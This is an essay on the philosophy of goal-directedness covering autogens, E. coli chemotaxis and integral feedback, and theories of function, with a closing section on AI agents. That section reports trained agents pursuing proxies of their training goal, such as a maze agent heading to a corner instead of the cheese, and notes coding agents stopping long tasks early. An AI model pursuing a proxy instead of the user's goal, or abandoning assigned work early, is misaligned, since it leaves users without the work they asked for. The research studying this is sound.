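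One way to assess this is to ask whether the autogen can be mistaken. Philosophers commonly require that a representation be capable of error, because no one could learn anything from a map that could not be inaccurate. An ordinary autogen can fail by breaking where there is no raw material, but it is hard to say what it would have been mistaken about, since its catalysts spill out and react with whatever is there.

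The variant with the sensitive shell is more promising. Its shell weakens when molecules of raw material attach to it. If a useless molecule of similar shape attached instead, the shell would break in a place where it couldn't be repaired, because it had responded to something that normally goes with good surroundings. That looks like a very simple false alarm. If any autogen represents something, this one does, and it represents the supply of raw material outside, not its own future form.

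"Discrimination" is harder to defend for the ordinary autogen. García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that a system must be able to compare its intact and broken states to tell them apart, and that the mutual dependence of catalysis and shell provides the standard of comparison. But nothing in the chemistry makes a comparison. A bottle of fizzy water also behaves differently when open and when sealed, but we wouldn't say it can tell the two states apart. Unlike the bottle, the autogen can close itself again, which is a reason to say that it repairs itself but not that it discriminates.

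They also argue that a crystal doesn't represent itself, even though each new layer repeats the pattern of the one below. They say that a crystal, like other self-organising processes, doesn't initiate work to counter a disturbance, and that its parts resemble one another only from an observer's point of view, whereas in an autogen earlier particles regenerate later ones.

Crystals are not easy to exclude. A crystal with a broken corner can grow it back in a suitable solution. Sodium chlorate forms left-handed and right-handed crystals, and when it crystallises in a stirred solution, nearly all the crystals can end up with the same handedness because they descend from fragments of one parent. Their form reflects their ancestry, regardless of who observes them. The sounder distinction is that the autogen makes its own building blocks from other molecules, while the crystal needs a solution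 that already contains them. This difference in production can be described without referring to representation.

### The participation criterion

Froese and his co-authors raise a deeper problem than vocabulary by asking what difference the autogen's supposed goal makes. Their *participation criterion* requires that a behaviour directed at an end be, in principle, "distinguishable by measurement from one without end-directedness". They add that the difference must not rest on physical factors that already have a complete explanation of their own.

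They illustrate the problem with a man called Sid who climbs a hill. Sid climbs because he wants to, but also because a complicated process in his brain sets his legs moving. If the brain process is enough to explain the climb, his wanting to climb seems to play no part in causing it.

The autogen faces the same problem in a simpler form. A chemist could predict everything the particle does by describing its reactions, collisions and pieces of shell, without mentioning a target. Froese and colleagues conclude that the autogen fails the criterion by construction, because its teleology makes no difference beyond that of the chemistry. They conclude the same about Swenson's law of maximum entropy production, which equates a system's goal with a general physical tendency.

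The autogen passes the first half of the test. Particles with linked processes should survive breakage in circumstances where particles with unlinked ones don't, and the Autogenic Automaton measured a difference of roughly this kind. The autogen fails the test only because of the added condition, which would exclude any account in which goals consist of physical arrangements, however good the account. The motion of molecules fully explains why a heated gas bursts its container, but it would be odd to conclude that the temperature of the gas made no difference. Deacon and García-Valdecasas can say that the target is related to the chemistry as temperature is related to the motion of molecules.

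Froese and his colleagues would answer that such a theory comes close to eliminating goals altogether. If the constraints cause everything the system does, then success or failure, which distinguishes a goal from a mere constraint, has no effect. This is a fair challenge to the view that value has effects of its own, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that some physical arrangements are goal-directed and others aren't.

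### Goals as a source of noise

Their alternative, *irruption theory*, assumes that an agent's motivations affect its body, that nobody can measure how they do so, and that the state of the body does not completely determine what the agent does. If all three are true, the influence of a goal should appear to an outside observer as unpredictability, which Froese calls an *irruption*.

Random disturbance alone would not get Sid up the hill. The theory therefore adds that living bodies can amplify small fluctuations into large ones and are organised to respond to the large ones in ways that suit their ends. In a minimal living system, such disturbances might slow the use of energy by making its chemistry less efficient. This would let the system hold back, which a convection cell cannot do.

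The first version of the chapter predicts that a system will produce entropy faster when it pursues an end. In the revised version, Froese and colleagues put the prediction mainly in terms of information, and expect the system's behaviour to become harder to compress into a short description. They cite research that associates mental effort with changes in the statistics of brain activity, and they call their proposal speculative and unusual.

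Finding more noise during purposeful behaviour would fit the theory, but also many ordinary explanations. A brain working on a difficult task is more active, and some of the extra activity will look random to anyone who can't measure all its causes. The theory holds that nobody can trace an irruption to its source, so it is unclear how any measurement could distinguish an irruption from a physical cause the experimenters had missed.

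Irruption theory faces a further difficulty under its own criterion. Noise has no direction, so whether an amplified fluctuation leads up the hill or into a ditch depends on how the body is organised to respond to it. That organisation is a set of physical constraints, and Froese and colleagues had objected to Deacon's account because its explanation rested entirely on constraints. Irruption theory seems to give the goal an effect, but to rely on the same kind of constraint to make that effect suitable.

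### Following a stand-in for value

*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) takes a position between these. It accepts that a purely physical system might be guided by what is good for it, but requires the system to respond, as it acts, to differences between better and worse. Behaviour that merely turns out well is not enough, even if natural selection explains why it usually does.

The article compares three minimal models. One, by Xavier Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert, is a network of chemical reactions that keeps producing itself as long as it has food. The less extra food the network would need to recover from a given state, the better that state is. The network therefore establishes norms, but nothing makes it follow them, so Barandiaran and Egbert had to add a rule that makes it seek more food. Similarly, a lethal dose of radiation is bad for people whether or not they can sense it,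 but because they can't, its badness doesn't influence where they walk.

The bead trees have the opposite strength and weakness. They readily follow a gradient toward higher current, but the experimental set-up steers them so much that it is doubtful whether they have norms of their own.

The autogen seems to combine the strengths of both, because the coupling that makes it an individual also repairs it. According to the article, however, its responses are too limited. An autogen either repairs itself or does not, whereas a living thing makes small adjustments among many states in which it could survive. The article also attributes the autogen's useful constraints to chance and selection, so the autogen did not adopt them because they were good for it.

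The article then suggests how early life might have done better. A simple organism could not sense everything that affects its survival, but it could take over a gradient that some physical process already follows and use it as a *proxy* for value. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the amount of food is such a proxy, because more food nearly always brings the network closer to safety. The article requires that the tendency to follow the gradient belong to the processes that make the individual what it is, and that those processes in turn affect the variables that steer the tendency.

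This is a plausible way to lower the demands on the first goal-directed systems, and it also explains why they would make mistakes. A proxy works only where it is correlated with what it stands for. An organism that moved toward warmth because warm water usually had plenty of food would also move toward a hot spring, which could kill it.

The proposal faces the same worry about chance and selection that the article raises about the autogen. Something must explain why an organism follows a gradient that helps it rather than one that harms it. If the explanation is that organisms with harmful proxies died out, then selection plays the same explanatory role here as it does for the autogen. The article's answer is that the organism also responds to the gradient in the present, through processes that sustain it.

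The autogen with the sensitive shell partly meets that standard. The amount of raw material on its surface is a proxy for its chances of repair, and the autogen's own reactions produce the shell that responds to that amount. The response is also graded, since the shell grows weaker as more molecules attach. But the particle can only break earlier or later, and cannot move toward a richer supply or away from a poor one.

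## A bacterium swimming toward food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can move toward a richer supply of what it needs, which even the sensitive autogen can't do. It is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and has no nervous system. Biologists know most of the molecules that guide its swimming, so they can explain in detail how it reaches food, but it is harder to say whether food is its goal.

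### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by spinning several long filaments called flagella. When all their motors turn anticlockwise, the cell moves forward in a *run* that lasts about a second. When a few motors switch to clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second, then swims off in a random new direction.

A bacterium is too small to measure a difference in concentration between its two ends, according to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*. Instead, it responds to whether the concentration of an *attractant*, such as the amino acid aspartate, rises or falls as it swims, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres per second along a line, and its runs between tumbles last 1.5 seconds on average going up the gradient and 1 second going down. One run each way, plus 0.2 seconds for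 two tumbles, takes 2.7 seconds and leaves the cell 10 micrometres further up. It therefore drifts toward the attractant at nearly 4 micrometres per second without ever choosing a direction.

Receptors in the cell's membrane control the tumbling. An active receptor makes an enzyme called CheA attach phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then travels to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. Attractant switches receptors off, so the cell tumbles less.

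If *E. coli* could not reset its receptors, it would soon stop responding in rich surroundings, because once attractant had switched off nearly every receptor, a further rise would make no difference. By slowly resetting them, it can follow gradients across a hundred-thousandfold range of background concentrations. An enzyme called CheR adds methyl groups (one carbon atom and three hydrogens) to the receptors, making them more active, and another, CheB, removes the groups. After a sudden rise in attractant, tumbling almost stops. Over the next few minutes, methyl groups build up and the tumbling rate returns to where it was. Biologists call this return *adaptation*.

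### Why the activity returns to the same level

Any reasonable feedback would bring the activity part of the way back. Early models could bring it all the way back only if the speeds of the reactions matched very precisely. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed an arrangement that needs no such matching. CheR works at its top speed whatever state the receptors are in, while CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. If M is the number of methyl groups and A is the number of active receptors, then in the simplest version

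dM/dt = R − BA/(K + A).

R and B are the top speeds of CheR and CheB, and K is the value of A at which CheB works at half its top speed. The number of methyl groups stops changing when

A = KR/(B − R).

The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in this result, so the activity settles at the same level in any uniform surroundings. Suppose R is 10 methyl groups per second, B is 40 and K is 900 receptors. The resting activity, A, is then 300. If attractant arrives and cuts A to 100, CheB removes only 4 groups per second while CheR still adds 10. The receptors gain methyl groups and become more active until A is 300 again. If CheB also worked on inactive receptors, the resting activity would depend on how many receptors were inactive, and therefore on the attractant.

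The number of methyl groups is a running total of how far the activity has been from its resting level, and for how long. Engineers call control by a running total *integral feedback*. The thermostat discussed earlier responds only to the present error, so with its dial at 20 °C the room settles at 18.5 °C. An integral thermostat would keep turning the heater up while the room was too cold. The room would reach 20 °C and stay there, with the heater at 1,500 watts, because the running total would keep the heater on after the error had gone.

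Negative feedback can respond to the size of an error, its accumulated total or how fast it is changing, but only responding to the accumulated total, called integral feedback, removes the error completely (Quanta Magazine, 2019). In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback. They also argued that any system that adapts perfectly without finely tuned parts must contain it in some form.

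### Testing the model

Barkai and Leibler first tested the idea by simulating a fuller model with several levels of methylation. When they randomly raised or lowered every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80% of the altered models still returned to within 15% of their earlier activity. The time they took to return varied much more.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) then tested this in living cells. They engineered bacteria so that an added chemical controlled how much CheR each cell made, up to nearly six times the normal amount in the data that Biocircuits reproduces. They filmed the cells before and after adding enough attractant to saturate the receptors. Cells with different amounts of CheR tumbled at very different rates and took very different times to adapt, but they returned to their own earlier rates almost equally precisely. The equation predicts this. If CheR's top speed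 rises from 10 to 15, the resting activity rises from 300 to 540 but is still the same at every concentration of attractant.

In later experiments, Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) found that adaptation becomes less precise as the concentration of attractant rises, as they report in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. One likely reason is that each receptor has room for only a few methyl groups, so the running total can't grow forever, just as an integral thermostat can't hold its set temperature on a night too cold for its heater. Precision also depends on the attractant. Wong-Ng, Melbinger and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* that cells adapt precisely to aspartate but not to serine, another amino acid.

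### What adaptation costs

Adaptation takes energy even when the surroundings are constant. Methyl groups make receptors more active, so without fuel to drive the reactions, active receptors would tend to gain methyl groups. But the feedback works only if active receptors lose them. The cell achieves this by adding the groups in one reaction, which uses up a fuel molecule called SAM, and removing them in a different one.

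Sartori, Granger and colleagues (2014), in *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation*, calculated the energy needed to respond to a step change in attractant concentration and then adapt to it. This is about 10% of the energy the cell uses over the same time just to keep the sensing system running. The attractant supplies part of the energy as it binds, and SAM supplies most of the rest. With this energy, the receptor records less than one bit about whether the concentration is high or low, because its few methylation levels overlap between the two cases.

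Adding methyl groups takes little of a cell's energy. If 200 molecules of CheR each add one group every six seconds, at about 25kT per group, they use about 800kT per second. A growing *E. coli* uses tens of millions of kT per second. When cells slowly run out of energy in a poor medium, they take longer to adapt but still adapt about as accurately.

So the resting activity fits Deacon and García-Valdecasas's definition of a target state very well. Maintaining it takes work against what the chemistry would otherwise do, and its level depends on enzymes inside the cell. Those enzymes act like the thermostat's dial, except that the cell makes them itself.

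### Signal, food or survival

García-Valdecasas writes in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is presumably pursuing some good. That good could be the food or the survival that the food makes possible. Few people would say that the bacterium swims to keep 300 receptors active.

A cell in plain water and a cell in a uniform rich broth settle at roughly the same signalling activity, so holding that level can't be the same as having found food. Even in ordinary swimming, the two conflict. While a cell climbs a gradient, attractant rises faster than methylation can compensate, so activity stays below its resting level. This drop lengthens the cell's runs, and a cell that corrected it instantly would never climb. Adaptation helps the cell climb by keeping its receptors sensitive.

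Experiments with attractants that *E. coli* can't digest show that the cell follows particular chemicals, whether or not they feed it. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that the bacterium swims toward several such attractants, and that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swim toward galactose. *E. coli* also ignores some chemicals that it can use very well. Many laboratories now study its swimming with methylaspartate, a modified form of aspartate that attracts the cell but doesn't feed it. A cell in the middle of a patch of methylaspartate has climbed the gradient successfully and its signalling has returned to normal, but it will starve if it stays there.

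Reaching food also doesn't guarantee that the cell survives. If a drop of sugar solution contained an antibiotic that the cell couldn't sense, the cell would swim in, feed and die.

The attractant is therefore a proxy for value, in the sense introduced in the last section. A scrambling test that cut the link between the cell's movements and the local concentration of methylaspartate would not harm the cell.

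*E. coli* does have some information about its own condition. Another receptor, Aer, responds to changes in the cell's energy production, so a cell whose energy supply improves as it swims also tends to keep going. This brings its behaviour closer to what is good for it, but Aer's signal is also a proxy and would not alert the cell to the antibiotic.

The cell's machinery does not determine whether the bacterium's target is food, survival or a particular signalling level. The signalling level is the only one with a definite value that the cell's own parts maintain, and survival is the only one whose loss ends the cell. Calling food the target requires a reason to single it out from everything else the bacterium's receptors respond to, and the best-known reason comes from evolution.

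### Targets from the history of selection

*Selected-effect* theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s and 1990s, define a trait's function as the effect that led natural selection to favour it. Swimming toward aspartate presumably spread because it brought the ancestors of *E. coli* to food. Methylaspartate was never food for those ancestors, so on this view a cell that swims toward it has failed to reach its goal, even though every part of the cell is working normally.

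Explaining a trait's purpose by its history can account for an individual having a trait that fails to do what it is for. A mutant bacterium with a broken receptor still has a receptor *for* finding food, because of what such receptors did in the population it came from. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) acknowledge this strength, although they reject the historical approach.

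As mentioned at the start, Deacon and García-Valdecasas object that selection needs organisms that already work to stay alive and reproduce. If working to continue one's own existence is already a way of having an end, then selection can change ends and add new ones, but it can't have produced the first ones.

A selected-effect theorist can deny that selection requires things that protect themselves or gather material. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA from a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks. They repeatedly moved a little of the mixture into a fresh tube, which favoured the strands that were copied fastest. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83% of its length. Selection acted on these strands even though they did nothing to protect themselves or gather material.

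Deacon and García-Valdecasas could answer that the experimenters did work the strands didn't do, and that there were no experimenters before life began. But a natural setting, such as a pore in a warm rock with a steady supply of chemicals, might have done that work instead. The objection shows that selection needs things that persist and get copied, but not that they must already have targets of their own.

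I think selected-effect theories have more trouble with present-day cases than with the distant past. The bacterium imagined earlier, which chemists assemble molecule by molecule, has no ancestors, so on these theories its receptors would have no function until selection had acted on its descendants. Many selected-effect theorists accept this, but it means that two cells with the same parts, behaving the same way with the same results, would differ in whether they had a goal.

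### Targets from a cell that makes itself

Nahas (2025) explains in *Organisms as Agents* that Kant separated two puzzles about organisms. The first was how such intricate order could arise, which many people think Darwin solved. The second was how some ordered things come to grow, repair themselves and act for ends of their own. Kant suggested that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others.

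In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave this idea a modern form, which they called *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own boundary and the components that carry out the processes. Their smallest example was a cell. They called living systems purposeless machines and thought that aims exist only in an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, and in an article with Andreas Weber, published after Varela's death, he argued that living systems have real purposes.

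Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others have since restated the idea in terms of constraints. An enzyme constrains a reaction, but it eventually wears out and has to be replaced. In *closure of constraints*, each constraint in a set depends on others in the set to exist. CheR helps *E. coli* find food, the food supplies the ribosomes with energy and raw material, and the ribosomes make more CheR. On this account, the target is the continued existence of the whole arrangement. Swimming toward food has a function because of what it contributes to that now, so it has the same function in the bacterium with no ancestors.

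This account has more trouble with a cell in a well-stirred flask of broth. The food is spread evenly, so swimming uses energy and gains the cell nothing. If functions depend on present contributions, the flagella seem to have no function while the broth is being stirred. Selected-effect theories don't have this problem. Defenders of closure can reply with an idea that Barandiaran and Rama take from Christensen and Bickhard, that the rest of the organism *presupposes* what a part does. The body relies on the heart to pump at a rate that suits its other organs, even when the heart fails to do so. This reply works well for a failing heart, but less well for the flagella, because nothing else in the cell currently relies on them.

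García-Valdecasas objects that autopoiesis is too broad a criterion. His example is a ring of catalysts like the autogen's, but without a shell. Its reactions depend on one another, form a kind of unit and regenerate their own components, so it meets most of Varela's criteria. But nothing benefits from the cycle, because the new catalyst molecules are different molecules from the old ones, and the "set" they all belong to is only an abstraction.

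Maturana and Varela had anticipated the example and denied that such a cycle is autopoietic, because its shape in space is determined by a container that doesn't depend on the reactions. García-Valdecasas finds this exclusion somewhat arbitrary. Varela himself said that a system is living because of its process and not its materials, so García-Valdecasas doesn't see why a physical wall should be essential.

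Maturana and Varela seem to have the better argument here. They required a wall that the network itself produces, whatever the material, and producing a wall is a process like any other. The case for the autogen depends on the same point, since only the shell it makes distinguishes it from the cycle that García-Valdecasas wants to exclude.

He objects that closure of constraints doesn't specify who benefits. He argues that constraints that support one another form an individual only when a higher-order constraint holds them together. He also warns against confusing what a part makes possible with what it is for. For example, hearts are necessary for heart attacks, but heart attacks are not their function.

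Closure can exclude heart attacks, because they don't help maintain the body that makes the heart. The demand for a higher-order constraint is more puzzling. If the mutual dependence of two processes is enough to make an autogen an individual with interests, it is hard to see why the much richer dependence among a bacterium's parts isn't enough.

### Goals that come and go

Survival is too general a goal to explain why an animal does one thing rather than another at a given moment. Barandiaran and Rama try to explain this for animals with nervous systems. They accept that living things maintain themselves, and add that habits of movement and perception form a second self-maintaining network, since each habit grows stronger with use. They propose that particular goals are temporary attractors in this network.

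They recognize that a goal can't be just an ordinary attractor. If a goal were the state in which a system ends up, no system could fail to reach its goal, and the final goal of every organism would be to die. An animal also stops pursuing a goal once it reaches it, whereas a marble stays at the bottom of its bowl. Their model is closer to a ball on an elastic sheet that changes shape as the ball rolls. Each temporary goal is also a means to a wider one, and the widest is to maintain the whole system. For example, someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass tries the fridge, then the pantry, then a shop and finally a café, and goes back for the glass after finding the drink.

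They set three requirements. First, the goal must shape the behaviour from its start, or from the point when it becomes an action. Second, the agent must be able to correct for disturbances or switch to another method during the behaviour. Third, the result must affect what the agent does next, so that success leads on to something else, while failure leads to an adjusted attempt, a new method or giving up. Behaviour that simply repeats regardless of the result fails the third requirement.

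Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that babies make between about 8 and 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches. A few seconds later, the baby reaches for A. They describe two competing attractors, one from the habit of reaching for A and one from the fresh memory of B. The baby is still trying to get the toy, and looks to the adults more often after failing to find it. Barandiaran and Rama can therefore explain error by a conflict within the baby's present organisation, without appealing to evolution.

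They don't apply these requirements to bacteria, and *E. coli* would meet them only in part. It corrects for disturbances, since a cell that gets turned around soon tumbles and tries again. But it runs and tumbles all the time, whether or not there is anything to find, so no search for food ever begins. It falls furthest short on the ending, because a cell that reaches the middle of a patch of methylaspartate keeps swimming around there much as it would around real food. The failure to find food affects its behavior only later, through a different mechanism. *E. coli* makes few flagella while it has plenty of glucose and more when the glucose runs out, so a hungry cell's descendants may swim better, but they will still head for methylaspartate.

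## AI agents whose goals come from training

An AI agent is a program that chooses one action after another, such as moves through a maze or commands on a computer. In most current agents, a neural network makes these choices, and people train the network instead of writing out what it should do. The agent can then make much the same mistake as a bacterium that swims toward methylaspartate: it may pursue something that was only correlated with success during training.

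### A maze agent with two weights

Training changes a network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to its input. People choose a *loss*, a number that is high when the network does badly. A program then changes the weights a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest.

Suppose an agent with only two weights, a and b, starts in a long corridor with an exit at one end. Its input s is 1 if the exit is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. It steps right with probability

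p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bs))).

The weight a is a tendency to go right regardless of where the exit is, and b is a tendency to go toward the exit. Both start at zero, so at first the agent steps at random. During training the exit is always on the right, so only the sum of the weights matters, and each adjustment raises a and b equally. The loss is −ln p, and the first two adjustments might cut it from 0.69 to 0.31 and then to 0.19. Once both weights reach 2, the agent steps toward the exit 98% of the time.

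If someone now moves the exit to the left, the two weights cancel and the agent steps at random. If a had started at 2, training to the same loss would have given a = 3 and b = 1, and the agent would step away from the moved exit 88% of the time. But if a had started at zero and the exit had been on the left in half the training runs, a would have stayed at zero while b grew. Once b reached 4, the agent would step toward the exit 98% of the time, whichever side the exit was on.

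This last agent has both persistence and plasticity. It reaches the exit in about ten steps from ten squares away, and if someone pushes it back three squares, it needs about three more steps. If someone moves the exit behind it, it turns around. Yet in corridors with the exit on the right, its loss is the same as the other two agents'.

Training is more like a marble settling in a bowl. The loss falls as the marble's energy does, and the final weights depend on their starting values and on a loss function and a set of mazes that the weights did nothing to produce. The resemblance is only formal, because a computer has to do work to make each adjustment, and the loss is not a physical quantity like free energy. But in Deacon and García-Valdecasas's terms, the boundary conditions of training are all external.

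Larger networks make the same mistake. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent often went to the corner anyway. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it used that skill to reach the wrong place.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition of an *optimizing system* that covers both training and the trained agent. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

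One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess, x, to lower (x² − 2)². With a suitable step size, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39, and approaches 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 2 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 1.2 and it approaches 1.414 again. Few programs would recover if someone overwrote one of their numbers.

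A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, though a weak one. Balls bouncing around a billiard table aren't, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley makes the valley system stronger, since the robot could lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. Flint sees only a difference of degree between the ball alone and the ball with a robot, whereas Deacon and García-Valdecasas would call the ball alone terminal and the ball with a robot target-directed.

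Two of Flint's other measures come closer to their distinction. *Retargetability* is how easily a tiny change to a system gives it a different target. Reversing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the top of the valley, and changing b from 4 to −4 makes the maze agent avoid exits. No comparably small change makes a ball roll somewhere else. *Duality* is how separable the part that steers is from the part it steers. A robot moving a vase is highly dual, and a single wrong bit in its memory can disable it, whereas a tree is not highly dual and can grow back from a stump.

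The two measures rank the robot and the tree in opposite orders. The robot is easier to retarget than the tree, because giving a tree a new leaf shape would take the same genetic change in all its cells. But the tree rebuilds the parts that direct its growth, and the robot doesn't. Deacon and García-Valdecasas care most about that difference.

Whether something counts as an optimizing system under Flint's definition also depends on how we describe it, because the set of target states has to be small. Sugar spreading through tea doesn't qualify, because an even spread covers nearly all the possible arrangements. The marble qualifies only if we follow its position and ignore the heat, since the bottom is a small part of the bowl. If we also count the arrangements of the bowl's atoms, the marble's resting state covers nearly all the possibilities.

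### Where the observer draws the line

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, thinks all goals depend on where an observer draws the boundary of a system. When a system reaches a goal, many starting states lead to few final ones, so its entropy falls. Samengo also argues the converse, that an observer can ascribe a goal to anything whose entropy falls. Because the basic laws of physics are reversible, the information about the starting state can't disappear, so it must have moved outside the observer's boundary.

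In Samengo's example, a version of Maxwell's demon lets gas molecules pass only from right to left. With 100 molecules, the gas goes from 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements between the two sides to one. Someone who watched only the gas could say it wants to shrink. But the demon's memory now holds 100 bits about where the molecules started, and the total entropy of the gas and demon has not changed.

This seems too broad, since it would also give a goal to red-hot iron, which loses entropy as it cools and reaches room temperature from many starting temperatures. Samengo replies that people ascribe goals only when doing so is an efficient way to predict what will happen, and not when the source of order is obvious. If the demon worked only on some days, ascribing to the gas a goal of shrinking would predict badly on the others. This is a plausible account of why people ascribe goals, but it implies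 that the iron could have a goal for someone who knew nothing about the cool room around it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, using the theory of *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards. They argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a *reference frame*, which consists of a boundary, a set of variables that count as causes, a way to tell meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a standard for what counts as adapting. The maze agent's boundary, for example, could include or exclude the random-number generator that turns p into a step. Without a rule against trivial goals, even a rock could count as having a goal, such as convincing everyone that it is a rock.

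*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on a frame of reference, it belongs to the observer's perspective and not to the system. Dependence on a frame isn't enough to show this. A train's speed also depends on a frame, but once someone has chosen to measure it relative to the track, it is a fact that the train is moving at 80 kilometres an hour. The greater difficulty is that Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to make it. Some questions also have the same answer in every frame. For example, an AI agent's network did not make the chips it runs on, wherever one draws the agent's boundary.

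### Measuring how hard a model tries

Researchers who measure goal-directedness in AI usually fix the frame by giving the system a task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a language model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀).

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from random choices, and R* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Testing each ability separately gives an estimate of R*. The measure of goal-directedness is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a model that makes full use of its abilities, even if it performs poorly.

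In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks without being told the blocks' heights. Suppose there are three blocks to choose from, 6, 8 and 9 centimetres tall. Towers built from random pairs average 15.3 centimetres. If a separate test shows that the model measures well enough to average 16.8, but its towers average only 16.2, it has achieved 0.9 of a possible 1.5 centimetres of improvement over random choice, so its score is 0.6.

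Each measurement is typically off by about 10%, so a single measurement of the 8-centimetre block is off by about 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 is off by about 0.2. All the models Everitt and colleagues tested took fewer measurements when measuring was the first part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on.

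Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. On a building task in which a fifth of their actions came out at random, both did nearly as well as their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But a low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. The researchers point out that developers may also train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing a different goal.

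Newer agents still stop early on some long tasks. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, to collect a given number of distinct items from software repositories. The agents completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition when the tasks required 100.

### Looking inside the agent

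A score of this kind can't show whether an agent failed because it wasn't pursuing the goal or because it was mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by having GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model, find its way through mazes written as text.

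Swapping the start and the exit, or rotating or mirroring the maze, made no significant difference to the model's performance, so its success didn't depend on a fixed habit like the weight a. But the model sometimes picked up keys that opened nothing. It did so in 17% of runs when the maze contained such a key, and 67% of the time when the key was on one of two equally short routes. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. If so, a key is a proxy for success, as methylaspartate is for food.

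Arghal and colleagues also trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The resulting maps were blurry, but even in the largest mazes they placed the exit within two squares of its true position on average. About 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. Some of these moves could match the map by chance, since often two of the four possible moves are equally good. The researchers also found no simple way to change the model's moves by altering the activity from which they read the maps, so it isn't clear that the maps guide the moves. Still, this is much better evidence of a mistaken representation than anything in the ordinary autogen.

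Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals in a language model that was writing code to carry out a list of steps. They focused on its *attention heads*, the parts that bring in information from earlier in the text. Using 122 of these heads, they could predict what the model would do next three tokens (word fragments) before it began, and they were right more than 90% of the time. They then copied the heads' output into a run in another programming language. In up to 96% of cases, the model performed the same operation in that run, using different code.

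The activity of these heads plays nearly the same role as a person's intention to lift a box. It exists before the action, helps to cause it, and can lead to the same result by different means.

But the model's design limits how long it can pass this state along from one word to the next, so it can't hold on to the state as a person might hold on to an intention. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead repeatedly rereads the task, compares it with the code so far and works out what remains. When they changed, partway through a step, what the heads read from the task description, the model switched to a different step. The target is therefore mainly in the user's text, much as the thermostat's is in the position of its dial.

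In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either behaviour or internal activity can reveal a system's goal objectively. A mouse that runs toward cheese might have the goal of eating that piece, of eating any cheese, or of not being hungry. Experiments can rule out some of these, just as moving the exit separates the three maze agents. They can't rule out every alternative, but most scientific explanations have the same limitation.

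### Whose goals are they?

A bacterium makes its own receptors, whereas a language-model agent gets its weights from training, its task from a user, and its chips and electricity from a company. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) conclude that only organisms are true agents, because the purposes of machines come from outside. Like García-Valdecasas and Deacon, they trace value to an organism's constant risk of falling apart, and they think real motivation can come only from that risk.

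Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can fully do what organisms do when they pick out what matters in an open-ended world. They reason that an algorithm works only on problems already defined for it. A second algorithm could define the problem, but a third would then have to define the second one's problem, and so on. This second argument is weaker, because language-model agents routinely turn vague requests into definite plans. If that is only imitation, they need to say what an imitation would fail to do. The argument about risk doesn't depend on this one, since an agent could be excellent at working out what matters to a user even if nothing mattered to the agent.

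Hamidi and Deacon call the norms of a reinforcement-learning agent "borrowed", because an engineer supplies the reward. Engineers sometimes add a reward for curiosity, so that the agent explores without instructions, but this only adds another goal that people designed. For Hamidi and Deacon, only something like the autogen, which produces the conditions for its own survival, has norms that are not borrowed.

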